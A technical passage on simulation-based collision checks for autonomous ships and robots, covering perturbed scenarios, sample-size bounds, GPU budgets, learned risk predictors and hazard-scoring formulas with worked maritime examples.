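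The choice of time step also trades accuracy against computation. A half-hour rollout with one-second steps has 1,800 steps, so 52 rollouts need 93,600. Longer steps save computation, but two ships closing at 20 knots move about 309 metres relative to each other in 30 seconds. If the program measures their distance only every 30 seconds, the smallest distance it records could be about 150 metres even when the ships collide. That error is tolerable when the required distance is 1.5 nautical miles, but not on a river, where Tran and colleagues use a sideways safety distance of only 10 metres. The step must also be short enough to follow the rudder and autopilot, or numerical errors can make the simulated ship weave.

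### Simple, detailed and learned simulators

A kinematic simulator describes motion without calculating forces. Tran and colleagues use one for own ship. At each step, the course moves part of the way towards the desired course, and the ship advances at its commanded speed. This takes only a few arithmetic operations, but it relies on a controller to compensate for wind, current and errors in the model. When the commanded speed is zero, the simulated ship stays where it is, whereas a real ship would need to keep using its engine to hold its position against the current.

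Simple limits on acceleration can be misleading as well. With the limits in the table, the container ship stops from about 16 knots in 147 metres, less than its own length, while real ships of that size need several times their length. This error may do little harm in a model meant to generate traffic, but a check that used the same limits for own ship would greatly overestimate how well stopping works.

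For a robot that handles objects, the designer can use a physics engine, a program that calculates the forces between solid bodies when they touch. Unlike a kinematic model, it can predict that a cup will tip over when the gripper knocks its handle. But it needs the shape, mass and friction of every relevant object, and it has to simulate each contact in many small steps. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would first have to estimate these properties from its cameras, and if it mistook a bottle for empty, the simulated bottle would move wrongly in every rollout.

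A world model learns from recordings how actions change what the cameras see, so nobody has to describe the scene by hand. Some world models generate video of the future. Others, called latent predictors, compress the present images into a set of numbers, the latent state, and predict how these numbers will change. Another network can then estimate the risk of a collision from the predicted numbers, without generating the future images. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which planning took 16 seconds per action with a latent predictor and about 4 minutes with a video model. Both figures are for a full search for a good action, which takes much longer than scoring a fixed list of candidates.

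### A learned predictor for robots

Zhong and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology, combine a latent predictor with a conventional safety check. At each decision, their system works as follows:

1. An encoder converts 16 video frames into a latent state. It does this once, however many candidates there are.
2. A learned policy, a numerical planner and a library of ready-made skills propose candidates. In the tests there were 16.
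3. The predictor runs each candidate two seconds ahead from the same latent state.
4. Small networks called risk heads read each rollout. They estimate its progress on the task, the probabilities that the robot will collide, get stuck or fail, and how uncertain the prediction is. A weighted sum of these estimates, together with a penalty for effort and jerky movement, gives the candidate's score.
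5. A "shield" removes every candidate that breaks a fixed limit. It contains no learned parts. Among other things, it checks the space the robot will sweep through against a map of obstacles, and whether the robot can still brake safely afterwards.
6. The robot begins the remaining candidate with the lowest score, then repeats the process. If none remains, it uses a backup action.

The shield filters the candidates, and the robot uses the learned score to choose among those that pass. The shield also predicts motion, but from the robot's known dimensions and limits. If the learned predictor wrongly rates a dangerous movement as safe, the shield can still reject it, provided that the obstacle is on the map. A pane of glass that the depth sensor misses won't be on the map, so the shield won't prevent a collision with it.

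The risk heads need examples of failure, so the researchers recorded a deliberately under-trained policy, and about 12 per cent of the examples were failures. They then tested the predictor on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Given one case that ended in a collision and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the collision 88 per cent of the time. A version that ignored the candidate action did so 84 per cent of the time, so much of this accuracy seems to come from recognising dangerous scenes. Recognising dangerous scenes is of little use for choosing an action, because a predictor that ignores the action gives every candidate in a scene the same risk.

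Zhong and colleagues use the share of collisions missed as their main safety measure. Their full predictor missed 14 per cent, while one built on an earlier video model's features missed 21 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers set each method's alarm threshold to catch 90 per cent of collisions in a validation set, so any method should miss about 10 per cent on similar data, yet random guessing missed 88 per cent. They attribute the spread in miss rates to testing the thresholds on separate data, but ordinary variation between samples would not produce such a large gap.

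The tests of the whole system are more informative. Each version ran 600 episodes of ten long tasks in the simulator:

| Version | Task completed | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed candidate, no check | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Learned ranking and shield | 62% | 3% |
| Best candidate, chosen with hindsight | 74% | 1% |

Most of the reduction in collisions comes from the shield. Adding the learned ranking lowers the collision rate from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of about six episodes that could easily be chance. The ranking mainly helps the robot finish its task. With both, the completion rate is 7 percentage points higher than with the shield alone, which is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.014), but only 3 points higher than with the ranking alone, which isn't (p ≈ 0.29), as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't test the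 system on a real robot and haven't yet run a planned comparison across different types of robot.

On a computer suitable for a robot, encoding took 78 milliseconds, each of the 16 rollouts took 31 milliseconds, and the shield took 14 milliseconds. A complete decision typically took 590 milliseconds, which is too slow for a robot's control loop. The robot therefore uses the latest available ranking instead of waiting for the predictor, and applies the shield in every control cycle.

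### When hours are available

Operators on Earth can't be relied on to stop a robot on Mars in time, because a signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to arrive, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Engineers therefore plan each drive in advance and have far more time to check it than is available for checking a ship's turn.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, an AI model. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the developer's account, says that the model also wrote the commands. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the laboratory's engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, before sending them. They checked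 more than 500,000 telemetry variables to confirm that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Geo News' *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars* reports that the plan needed one minor adjustment after the tests.

The ship check compares 52 rough predictions and picks one without human help, whereas the rover team examined a proposed plan in great detail and could correct it. The rover simulation is good at finding commands the rover can't carry out. It can't reveal soft ground that is missing from its terrain data, and soft ground trapped an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how often the digital twin would catch a dangerous plan.

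The rover still makes quick checks on Mars after the detailed simulation on Earth. The planned route is a series of waypoints, and the rover finds its own way between them. Space.com's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* describes a video of the second drive in which black lines show the alternative routes the rover evaluated along the way.

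## Choosing the perturbed scenarios

The simplest forecast of another vessel's movement, a straight line at constant speed, prevents most collisions if its input data are good. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from a year of ship position reports in the Singapore Strait. A learned policy steered one large ship at a time through four crowded anchorage areas, while surrounding ships repeated their recorded movements. The policy collided in 20 to 45 per cent of episodes, depending on the area. The researchers then added a check that forecast the neighbouring ships' positions at constant velocity. If the forecast showed two hulls overlapping, the check replaced the policy's plan with a slowdown, a turn or a different plan for reaching the goal. The collision rate fell to between 1.1 and 3.4 per cent.

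The remaining collisions mostly involved moving ships. In one of the four areas, the check removed 98 per cent of the collisions with anchored ships, for which a constant velocity of zero is almost exactly right, but only 76 per cent of those with ships under way. The check also depended on clean data, and it no longer reduced collisions when Pham and colleagues added independent errors of 10 metres or more to the neighbours' positions at each step. A steady error of 10 metres would do less damage, because it shifts a ship's track without changing its direction, whereas independent errors also corrupt the velocity. If a program calculates velocity from two positions taken 10 seconds apart, independent errors of 10 metres in each produce a velocity error of about 1.4 metres per second.

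Perturbed scenarios can address both weaknesses, but the designer has to decide what to vary and by how much.

### The perturbations of 2016

Johansen and colleagues vary each obstacle's speed by ±1 metre per second (about 2 knots) and its direction of travel by ±3 degrees. Including the unperturbed values, this gives three speeds and three directions, or nine combinations. The table shows the closest approach, in nautical miles, for each combination in the head-on encounter, for the candidate action in which own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard.

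| Speed of the other ship | 3° to its port | Straight on | 3° to its starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 knots | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 knots | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 11.9 knots | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

If own ship must pass at least 1.5 nautical miles from the other ship, the turn is acceptable in all nine scenarios. A 22-degree turn would just meet this limit if the other ship behaved as predicted, but in the worst scenario own ship would pass only 1.2 nautical miles away. The coarse steps in the candidate list happen to give own ship enough margin here.

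Small errors of this kind represent imperfect measurement but not a decision by the other crew, so Johansen and colleagues add scenarios in which the other vessel turns to starboard, as the collision rules often require. The size of the turn may depend on the vessel's size and type, and on its distance from other vessels and shallow water. The researchers regard the timing of the turn as a major challenge, and let it begin at any time step within the horizon.

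In the head-on encounter, these scenarios distinguish between the 30-degree turns to port and to starboard, which look equally safe as long as the other ship holds its course. If own ship turns to port and the other ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at the same time, they collide. If the other ship turns 6 minutes later, they pass half a mile apart, and they pass 1.5 miles apart only if it waits 18 minutes. Including scenarios in which the other ship turns to starboard therefore makes the check favour the starboard turn that the rules require, even without a separate penalty for breaking them.

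With one-second time steps, the other ship's turn could begin at 1,800 different moments in half an hour. In this encounter, delaying the turn by 3 minutes changes the closest approach by a quarter of a mile, so the designer can simulate about ten starting times and still see roughly how the closest approach varies.

The 2016 list has no turn to port, however, and an immediate port turn by the other ship is what makes own ship's correct starboard turn end in a collision. Johansen and colleagues warn that some vessels will be unable or unwilling to follow the rules. A designer who takes this warning seriously would add port turns, probably with less weight.

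### What the perturbations changed

Johansen and colleagues demonstrate each kind of perturbation in its own simulated encounter. In one encounter, several vessels cross from port without giving way, although own ship has the right to stand on. With straight-line predictions, own ship passes between them and stays clear, but the researchers don't consider the path robust, partly because no option is obviously best. They then add four scenarios for each obstacle: faster, slower, 3 degrees to one side and 3 degrees to the other. Own ship now stops and waits for the vessels to pass.

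In the other encounter, a faster vessel is overtaking own ship while another crosses from starboard. Without the starboard-turn scenarios, own ship responds to the overtaking vessel's change of course with a series of course offsets, and its path becomes very unpredictable. With them, it slows down for a while and then makes a single turn, which is easier for the other crews to read and fits Rule 8 better.

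The benefit of the stop is less clear. A gap that depends on every vessel keeping its exact speed is risky, so waiting is reasonable. But own ship has the right to keep its course and speed, and the other crews may be counting on it to do so. If the designer makes the perturbations large enough, no gap will look safe, and own ship will stop whenever there is traffic. The two simulations show that perturbations can change a decision, but not how often the new decision is better.

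### Varying one obstacle at a time

With nine versions of each obstacle, eight obstacles give 9⁸ scenarios, about 43 million, for every candidate. If the check only needs the worst case, it can skip almost all of them.

Johansen and colleagues define a candidate's hazard as that of its most dangerous obstacle, apart from penalties that don't depend on the obstacles. Let h_i(s_i) be the hazard from obstacle i when it behaves according to version s_i. Then:

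max over all combinations of [max over i of h_i(s_i)] = max over i of [max over s_i of h_i(s_i)]

In the worst combination, the highest hazard comes from one obstacle, regardless of what the others do. The check can therefore test each obstacle's nine versions separately and keep the highest hazard, which takes 8 × 9 = 72 evaluations per candidate. The same shortcut works when all the obstacles share an error, such as a 2-degree error in own ship's compass. The program tries each compass error on each obstacle and again keeps the highest hazard.

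The equation holds only if an obstacle's hazard depends on nothing but its own version. Suppose a freighter is sailing parallel to own ship, a mile to starboard, behind a trawler. If the trawler slows down, the freighter has to turn, perhaps across own ship's bow. A check that varies one vessel at a time simulates the slow trawler with the freighter going straight on, and then the freighter turning by 3 degrees. It never simulates the freighter's swerve, which happens only in reaction to the trawler.

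The program therefore has to simulate interacting vessels together, as the driving method of Cunningham and colleagues does with vehicles. It can still avoid simulating every combination. If only three of the eight obstacles are close enough to influence one another, it needs 9³ = 729 combinations for that group and 9 versions for each of the other five, which makes 774 per candidate. However, it is difficult to decide in advance which vessels might react to which others. The shortcut also fails if own ship's candidate is a policy that responds to traffic, because own ship's path then depends on what all the obstacles do.

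### Sampling from the tracker's uncertainty

A fixed perturbation of 1 metre per second is the same size whether radar has followed a vessel for ten minutes or ten seconds. Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen (2020), in *On Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Ships Using Scenario-Based MPC*, tie the perturbations to the quality of the track instead. Their version, probabilistic scenario-based MPC, estimates a probability of collision in these steps:

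1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, estimates each obstacle's position and velocity. It also supplies their uncertainty, which defines a bell-shaped probability distribution.
2. The program simulates own ship's response to each candidate. At each point along the way, it draws 100 random samples from the distribution. Each sample is one possible position and velocity of the obstacle.
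3. It extends each sample in a straight line, does the same for own ship, and finds whether the obstacle would come within a safety distance of 40 metres. This counts as a collision. The samples that do so give a raw estimate of the probability.
4. A second Kalman filter smooths the raw estimates from one time step to the next. With 100 samples, a true probability of 30 per cent typically comes out between 25 and 35 per cent, so there is a good deal of noise to remove.
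5. The probability replaces the original measure of collision risk in the hazard score.

Tengesdal and colleagues compared this version with the original check in two simulated encounters. Own ship travelled at 9 metres per second, and both versions chose among 39 candidates every five seconds. The researchers deliberately set the tracking filter to assume that radar was much worse than it was, as a designer might for extreme weather. Each new track began with a speed of zero.

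In a head-on encounter, the original check used a track that wrongly showed the other vessel moving partly west for the first 37 seconds. The ship turned in the correct direction but came slightly closer than 40 metres to the other vessel. With the probabilistic version, it turned the same way and kept a larger distance. In the other encounter, which had 13 obstacles, the ship turned to port under the original check and slightly broke the collision rules, because the obstacles' initial speeds of zero made that turn look best. With the probabilistic version, it turned to starboard.

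The 2016 perturbations would probably not have been enough in these encounters. At first, the variance of each velocity component exceeded 20 (m/s)², or a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres per second. A range of 1 metre per second either way covers only about 18 per cent of such a distribution. Still, the researchers set up these two encounters to show why uncertainty matters, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare in ordinary traffic.

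The method also simplifies the uncertainty it samples. It keeps the spread constant over the whole horizon, although predictions get less certain with time. Tengesdal and colleagues justify this by arguing that other vessels will react and new measurements will arrive. Every sample is also a straight line, so none of them includes a vessel that turns partway through. Tengesdal's doctoral thesis, *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* (2022), extends the method by giving each obstacle several possible manoeuvres, each with its own probability.

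### How many samples are enough

Random sampling can miss a rare danger. If a candidate action breaks the distance limit in 1 per cent of possible scenarios, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no violation. A designer can calculate how many scenarios to sample to make missing a violation unlikely.

Let e be the violation probability the designer wants to rule out, N the number of independent scenarios per candidate, A the number of candidates, and b the accepted probability of error.

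1. If a candidate's true violation probability is e or more, a single random scenario shows no violation with probability at most 1 − e. All N show none with probability at most (1 − e)^N.
2. Any of the A candidates could be lucky in this way. The probability that at least one unsafe candidate shows no violations is therefore at most A(1 − e)^N.
3. The designer wants this to be no more than b. Solving A(1 − e)^N ≤ b for N gives

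N ≥ ln(A/b) / −ln(1 − e)

For the 52 ship manoeuvres and b = 0.1 per cent, the formula gives these numbers:

| Violation probability to rule out (e) | Scenarios per candidate (N) | Rollouts for 52 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 104 | 5,408 |
| 1% | 1,081 | 56,212 |
| 0.1% | 10,854 | 564,408 |

Tengesdal and colleagues use 100 samples, which is close to the first row. The comparison is rough because their method estimates a probability and smooths it over time, whereas the formula applies to candidates with no violations.

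The second step is necessary because the check picks the candidate that looks best, and with 52 to choose from, that one may look best only by chance. However, N grows slowly with the number of candidates. A single candidate would need 688 scenarios, and the 724 candidates of a list with 1-degree steps would need 1,343 each. N also grows slowly as the check is repeated. A half-hour encounter contains 360 passes at five-second intervals, and keeping the probability of error at 0.1 per cent over all of them together takes 1,667 scenarios per candidate instead of 1,081.

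Requiring zero violations can make the check too strict. Suppose the error in the other ship's direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Own ship's 30-degree turn then breaks the 1.5-mile limit if the other ship veers more than 8.4 degrees towards it, which happens in about one in 390 scenarios. That rate is well below 1 per cent, but a sample of 1,081 scenarios would still contain at least one violation 94 per cent of the time. A designer who wants to accept such a turn can allow a few violations, but this requires a larger sample and a slightly more complicated formula.

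The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the program draws its scenarios. A deliberate 30-degree turn to port is ten standard deviations from the middle of that bell curve, so it will not appear in 56,000 rollouts or even in 56 million. If 2 per cent of crews made this turn, most of them early enough to break the limit, the true probability of a violation would exceed 1 per cent even though every rollout was safe. The designer could instead include the turn in 2 per cent of the scenarios, starting at a random moment in the half hour. About 22 of the 1,081 scenarios would then contain it, and in about 13 of those it would come early enough to break the limit. The 2 per cent would have to come from records of what crews do, and more computation can't correct a bad estimate.

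### The computing budget

If 56,212 rollouts each cover half an hour in steps of 10 seconds, the simulator must calculate about 10 million steps. Pham and colleagues measured how fast their simulator runs on two graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of similar calculations at once, and how fast an older simulator runs on an ordinary processor. The last column converts these speeds into the time for one pass of the check.

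| Simulator and hardware | Steps per second | Time for 56,212 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Older simulator, ordinary processor, 32 processes | 3,153 | 53 minutes |
| Consumer GPU, with collision checks | 530,000 | 19 seconds |
| Data-centre GPU, with collision checks | 1.28 million | 8 seconds |
| Consumer GPU, motion only | 3.1 million | 3.3 seconds |
| Data-centre GPU, motion only | 9.2 million | 1.1 seconds |

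Most of these times are too long for a decision every five seconds, and a more realistic simulation would take longer. The simulator's basic motion model moves a ship by whatever distance the policy commands, without simulating a rudder, engine or autopilot. Modeling these would take more computation per step, and using one-second steps would multiply the work by ten.

A program can avoid much repeated work if each candidate is a fixed command and only the other ship varies, because own ship's path for a given candidate is then the same in all 1,081 scenarios. The program can calculate 52 paths for own ship and 1,081 for the other ship, then compare them in pairs. With one-second steps, this takes about 100 million distance calculations, which an ordinary processor can finish within five seconds. All the candidates can share the 1,081 scenarios, because the second step of the derivation doesn't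 require their results to be independent. This shortcut no longer works if the scenarios also vary the wind or current, which affect own ship's path, or if the other ship reacts to own ship.

Parallel hardware matters in those cases. *Ship Collision Avoidance and Anti Grounding Using Parallelized Cost Evaluation* (Tengesdal, Johansen and colleagues, 2022) implements probabilistic scenario-based MPC on a GPU and includes the risk of running aground. The parallel version ran faster than the alternative as the number of candidates, obstacles and prediction scenarios increased. It required relatively little computation, and Tengesdal's thesis reports that it also worked in full-scale experiments.

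The five-second limit can also vary. At a distance of 8 nautical miles, own ship can take half a minute to run a large sample, since the other ship comes only about 300 metres nearer in that time. Meanwhile, it can run a small set of scenarios every few seconds in case another vessel manoeuvres suddenly.

### Searching for the most damaging outcome

Most random scenarios add little to the check because nothing dangerous happens in them. In the bell curve example, it takes 390 draws on average to find one in which own ship's turn breaks the limit. A search can find one in a few steps. It starts with the other ship veering 3 degrees towards own ship, which gives a closest approach of 1.9 nautical miles. Veering 10 degrees reduces this to 1.4 miles, 20 degrees to 0.7 and 30 degrees to zero. At each step, the search keeps changing the scenario in the direction that makes the outcome worse.

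*Fast discovery of influential outcomes for risk-aware MPDM* (Mehta, Ferrer and Olson, 2017) adds such a search to multipolicy decision-making, where the candidates are whole driving behaviours. The original method scores each policy by its expected performance over random samples of the present situation. Mehta and colleagues point out that the choice depends on samples with very bad outcomes, and that random sampling may take many samples to find one. Their optimisation process changes the starting conditions to find these outcomes sooner.

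A follow-up paper, *Backprop-MPDM* (Mehta, Ferrer and Olson, 2018), calculates the direction of each step from the simulation itself. The method traces how a small change in a starting condition affects the final cost, much as training a neural network involves tracing an error back through the layers. According to the paper, earlier searches were already significantly better than random sampling, even though they relied on a heuristic function. The calculation needs a simulator in which the cost changes gradually, so it gives no useful direction if a pedestrian either steps off the kerb or doesn't.

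The search also needs a limit on what counts as plausible. Without one, it will always find some way for the other ship to hit own ship, and every candidate will look equally bad. The designer still has to choose this limit, and the choice can change the result: own ship's 30-degree turn passes the 1.5-mile test if the other ship can veer up to 8 degrees, but fails if the limit is 9. When a search finds nothing dangerous, the formula for N doesn't apply, because the scenarios weren't random. The search may have missed a dangerous scenario because it started in the wrong place.

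Tengesdal's thesis combines searching with sampling. The 2020 method was poor at estimating low collision probabilities, so the thesis replaces its sampling with the cross-entropy method. The program draws some samples, finds the ones that come closest to a collision, and shifts the distribution towards them before drawing again. It then weights each sample to correct for the shift, so the result is still a probability under the original distribution. This gives precise estimates of rare collisions with a reasonable amount of computation, but it still misses any manoeuvre to which the original distribution gives no probability.

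### Bounding the worst case

A program can sometimes calculate a limit that covers every scenario instead of simulating thousands of them. Suppose the underside of a rover's body is 60 centimetres above the bottom of its wheels, and nobody can predict exactly where the wheels will stand. If the lowest ground that any wheel could touch is 10 centimetres below the average level, and the highest rock under the body is 30 centimetres above that level, the clearance is at least 60 − 10 − 30 = 20 centimetres, ignoring the small effect of tilt. The real clearance will nearly always be larger, because the wheels are unlikely to be at the lowest point just as the body passes over the highest.

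Applying the same approach to the head-on encounter shows how cautious a bound can be. If we assume only that the other ship makes at most 10 knots and can turn instantly in any direction, then after t hours it must be within 10t nautical miles of where it started. The 45-degree turn on the list isn't enough to guarantee that own ship, at its nominal speed, stays 1.5 miles away for half an hour, so it has to turn by at least 60 degrees. That turn protects own ship even from a vessel that is actively chasing it, but takes it 3.5 miles off its path by the time the ships would have met, compared with 2 miles for the ordinary 30-degree turn.

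Part of this caution comes from treating own ship's plan as fixed, when own ship would actually respond. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, account for such responses when planning a robot's motion. Their program uses a GPU to calculate a path, a controller that keeps the robot near it, and the set of all states that disturbances could push the robot into despite the controller's corrections. Those corrections can keep the set much smaller than it would otherwise be. The guarantee that the robot stays within the set still depends on the assumed size of the disturbances.

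For disturbances caused by other vessels, the program can use a branching plan, which has a shared first stretch and then a separate response to each scenario. This is possible because only one of the scenarios will happen, and own ship will soon be able to detect which. Suppose again that the other ship turns 30 degrees to port just as own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. If own ship detects this after 3 minutes and turns another 30 degrees, the ships pass 1.8 nautical miles apart. It could wait about seven and a half minutes and still keep 1.5 nautical miles away. The first 30-degree turn counts as safe if a safe response exists in every branch.

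Zhang, Lin and Grammatico (2025) calculate such plans in parallel across the scenarios and along the horizon in *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs*. In two automated-driving applications, their program was only competitive with solvers on ordinary processors when the horizon was short and the tree small. With a fixed list of candidates, own ship could choose among 52 commands now and 52 responses in each of the nine scenarios. This takes 52 × 9 × 52 = 24,336 rollouts, fewer than half as many as the random sample. However, the plan is safe only if the sensors detect the other ship's turn before the branches separate.

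## Scoring the hazard and picking an action

After the rollouts, the check uses a hazard formula to choose a single command based on all the predicted tracks. The formula reflects the designer's judgement of how close is too close and how large a detour is worth making to avoid a small risk.

### The 2016 formula

For each obstacle i and each moment t on the prediction horizon, Johansen and colleagues calculate a risk factor R and a collision cost C:

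R_i(t) = (1 / |t − t₀|^p) × (d_safe / d_i(t))^q if d_i(t) ≤ d_safe, otherwise 0

C_i(t) = K |v_own − v_i|²

The hazard score of a rollout is then

H = max over all i and t of [C_i(t) R_i(t) + κ_i μ_i(t)] + f + g

- The distance ratio compares the safe distance, d_safe, with the predicted distance to the obstacle, d_i(t). With the typical value q = 4, halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as high. Outside the safe distance the risk is zero.
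- The time factor reduces the weight of distant events. The present time is t₀, and p is typically 1, so a danger 30 seconds away counts ten times as much as one 300 seconds away. Johansen and colleagues justify this by the greater accuracy of short-term predictions and the shorter time left to act.
- The collision cost C grows with the square of the relative speed, as kinetic energy does. If own ship can't avoid every vessel, this term favours the gentler impact. The weight K can depend on the obstacle's type and size, and on which vessel has to keep out of the way.
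- The flag μ is 1 when own ship breaks Rule 14 or 15, and 0 otherwise. The weight κ sets the penalty.
- The term f penalises leaving the nominal course and speed, and also changing the previous command.
- The term g penalises running aground. Johansen and colleagues leave its form to the designer, who has to base it on chart data.

The full expression for f is

f = k_P (1 − P) + k_χ χ² + Δ_P + Δ_χ

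P is the propulsion command (1 for nominal speed, 0 for stop, −1 for full reverse) and χ is the course offset. Because the offset is squared, the penalty for a 60-degree turn is four times that for a 30-degree turn. Δ_P and Δ_χ penalize changes to the previous speed and course commands. The course penalties are generally higher to port than to starboard, in line with the collision rules. In the journal paper, Δ_P and Δ_χ are positive at the origin, which would penalize own ship for not changing anything. In Johansen and colleagues' companion paper they are zero there, which makes more sense.

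Taking the maximum means only the worst moment with the most dangerous obstacle counts. Passing three vessels at 400 metres scores no worse than passing one, and staying at that distance for five minutes scores no worse than staying for ten seconds. A sum would distinguish these cases, but it would also make every route through busy water look dangerous.

### A crossing with numbers

Own ship is heading north at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots. An obstacle 1,500 metres east and 1,500 metres north of it is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course, they collide after 300 seconds. The obstacle is on own ship's starboard side, so under Rule 15 own ship has to keep out of the way. The safe distance is 450 metres.

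The deviation and switching weights below come from *Collision Avoidance for ASVs Using Model Predictive Control* (Hagen, 2017), a master's thesis that implemented the 2016 method for a small autonomous boat. Hagen used these weights with a simple predictor that, like this example, treats turns and speed changes as instantaneous. A real ship would take time to respond, which would change the distances. The collision weight K is 25. The example leaves out grounding and, for now, the rule penalty.

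The penalty for turning 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians, is 1.3 × 0.524² = 0.36 for the deviation plus 0.9 × 0.524² = 0.25 for the change of command, a total of 0.6. The penalty for slowing to half speed is 4.0 × 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.5 = 3.75.

| Candidate | Closest approach, obstacle at 5 m/s | Score | Closest approach, obstacle at 4 m/s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | Collision | Unlimited | 234 m | 42 |
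| Turn 30° to starboard | 549 m | 0.6 | 417 m | 8.4 |
| Slow to 2.5 m/s | 671 m | 3.75 | 477 m | 3.75 |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 812 m | 1.4 | 721 m | 1.4 |

Suppose at first that the list doesn't include the 45-degree turn. At the expected speed, the 30-degree turn and slowing down both keep own ship outside the safe distance, so both have zero risk. Own ship therefore makes the 30-degree turn, which is the smaller deviation. The extra 122 metres that slowing would provide don't affect the choice.

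If the obstacle is moving at only 4 metres per second, it hasn't moved far enough west when own ship passes behind it. The turn brings the vessels within 417 metres of each other after 266 seconds, at a relative speed of 7.8 metres per second. The collision term is then 25 × 7.8² × (1/266) × (450/417)⁴, or about 7.8, and slowing down becomes the chosen action. The 1 metre per second error in the obstacle's speed that causes this change is the same size as the 2016 speed perturbation.

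Adding the 45-degree turn to the list makes a safe turn available again. It keeps the ship well outside 450 metres at either speed, with a much smaller penalty than slowing down. The check had to slow the ship only because the list lacked a slightly larger turn.

When the vessels touch, the distance is zero and the formula divides by zero. A program can prevent this by setting a minimum distance, such as 1 metre. Without one, every collision would get an infinite score, and the squared speed could no longer distinguish a gentle impact from a violent one.

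### When the rule penalty applies

The Rule 15 flag is set when an obstacle is close, to starboard of own ship, on a crossing course, and not overtaking. A crossing course differs from own ship's by more than 68.5 degrees. The Rule 14 flag works similarly for vessels on nearly opposite courses, and penalises passing with the other vessel to starboard. Both flags depend on the distance the designer counts as close.

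In the crossing, a close distance of 1,000 metres would penalise slowing down. The obstacle stays on own ship's starboard side until it crosses the bow 750 metres ahead, which triggers the flag even though Rule 15 calls for letting it pass ahead. With Hagen's weight of 3, the score for slowing would rise from 3.75 to 6.75. That wouldn't change either choice in the table, but it shows that the flag is only a rough test of whether own ship obeys the rule.

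Hagen found a more serious problem in a crossing with the same starting positions at one-fifth of the scale. The rules applied within 200 metres. The boat first turned slightly to port, then made a large turn to starboard and passed behind the obstacle. Hagen explains that the small port turn kept the predicted obstacle outside the 200 metres and so avoided the penalty, while a proper starboard turn had to be large and therefore scored badly. As the vessels drew closer, every port turn incurred the penalty and the starboard turn scored better. Another crew would have seen the boat begin to cross ahead and then turn to pass behind. Hagen suggests more careful tuning, or a penalty that depends on distance.

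Johansen and colleagues deliberately use the same boundary. In one of their simulations, own ship turns to port and passes ahead of several vessels crossing from starboard, because all of them remain beyond the close distance. Such a turn is acceptable only if that distance is large enough that the other crews don't feel threatened.

### Combining the scenarios

In the journal paper, Johansen and colleagues score every scenario and select the one with the lowest score. This works when each candidate has a single scenario, but with perturbed scenarios it would select the candidate with the lowest score in any one of them. If one scenario had the obstacle moving at 3 metres per second, keeping course would take own ship past it at 514 metres and score zero. Under the printed equation, own ship would then keep course, which ends in a collision if the obstacle moves at its expected speed.

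The program therefore has to combine the scores from each candidate's scenarios before it compares candidates. Johansen and colleagues do this explicitly in the companion paper, where each candidate gets the highest score among its scenarios. Alternatives are the average over all scenarios and the average over a fixed share of the worst ones, such as the worst tenth. In finance, this last measure is called conditional value at risk.

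Suppose the check runs 100 scenarios of the crossing. In 95 the obstacle does 5 metres per second, and in the other five it does 4. The three safest candidates get these combined scores:

| Method | Turn 30° | Slow down | Turn 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 | 1.0 | 3.75 | 1.4 |
| Average of the worst 20 | 2.6 | 3.75 | 1.4 |
| Average of the worst 10 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.4 |
| Worst case | 8.4 | 3.75 | 1.4 |

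Scoring by the average selects the 30-degree turn even when the 45-degree turn is available. The 30-degree turn is a smaller detour but has a 5 per cent chance of coming 33 metres too close. All the other methods select the 45-degree turn. If that turn isn't on the list, averaging the worst 20 selects the 30-degree turn and averaging the worst 10 selects slowing down, so the width of the tail matters as much as whether to use one.

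An average gives near-collisions more weight than this suggests, because of the fourth power in the formula. Passing at 100 metres carries about 300 times the risk of passing at 417 metres at the same moment, so one 100-metre pass in a hundred scenarios can dominate the average. But the result then depends heavily on how the formula treats very small distances.

Scoring an action by its worst case suits a short list of scenarios that the designer has chosen as plausible. It needs no probabilities, which are hard to estimate for other crews' decisions. It is less suitable for random sampling, because the worst of 10,000 samples is usually worse than the worst of 100, so a faster computer would make own ship more cautious. The average of the worst tenth stabilises as the sample grows, but it needs realistic probabilities, and a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 0.1 per cent makes up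 only a hundredth of that tail.

Johansen and colleagues point out that, for simple measurement errors, increasing the safe distance takes less computation than simulating extra scenarios. In the crossing, no single margin would suit all three actions. When the obstacle slows from 5 to 4 metres per second, the closest approach shrinks by 91 metres for the 45-degree turn, 132 for the 30-degree turn and 194 for slowing down. A margin large enough for slowing down would rule out safe turns.

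Tengesdal and colleagues combine the scenarios inside the formula. They replace R with their estimated probability of collision, sum the probability-weighted cost over the whole horizon, and use the total for the most dangerous obstacle. The sum treats successive moments as independent, which the researchers call conservative because own ship can collide with the same obstacle only once.

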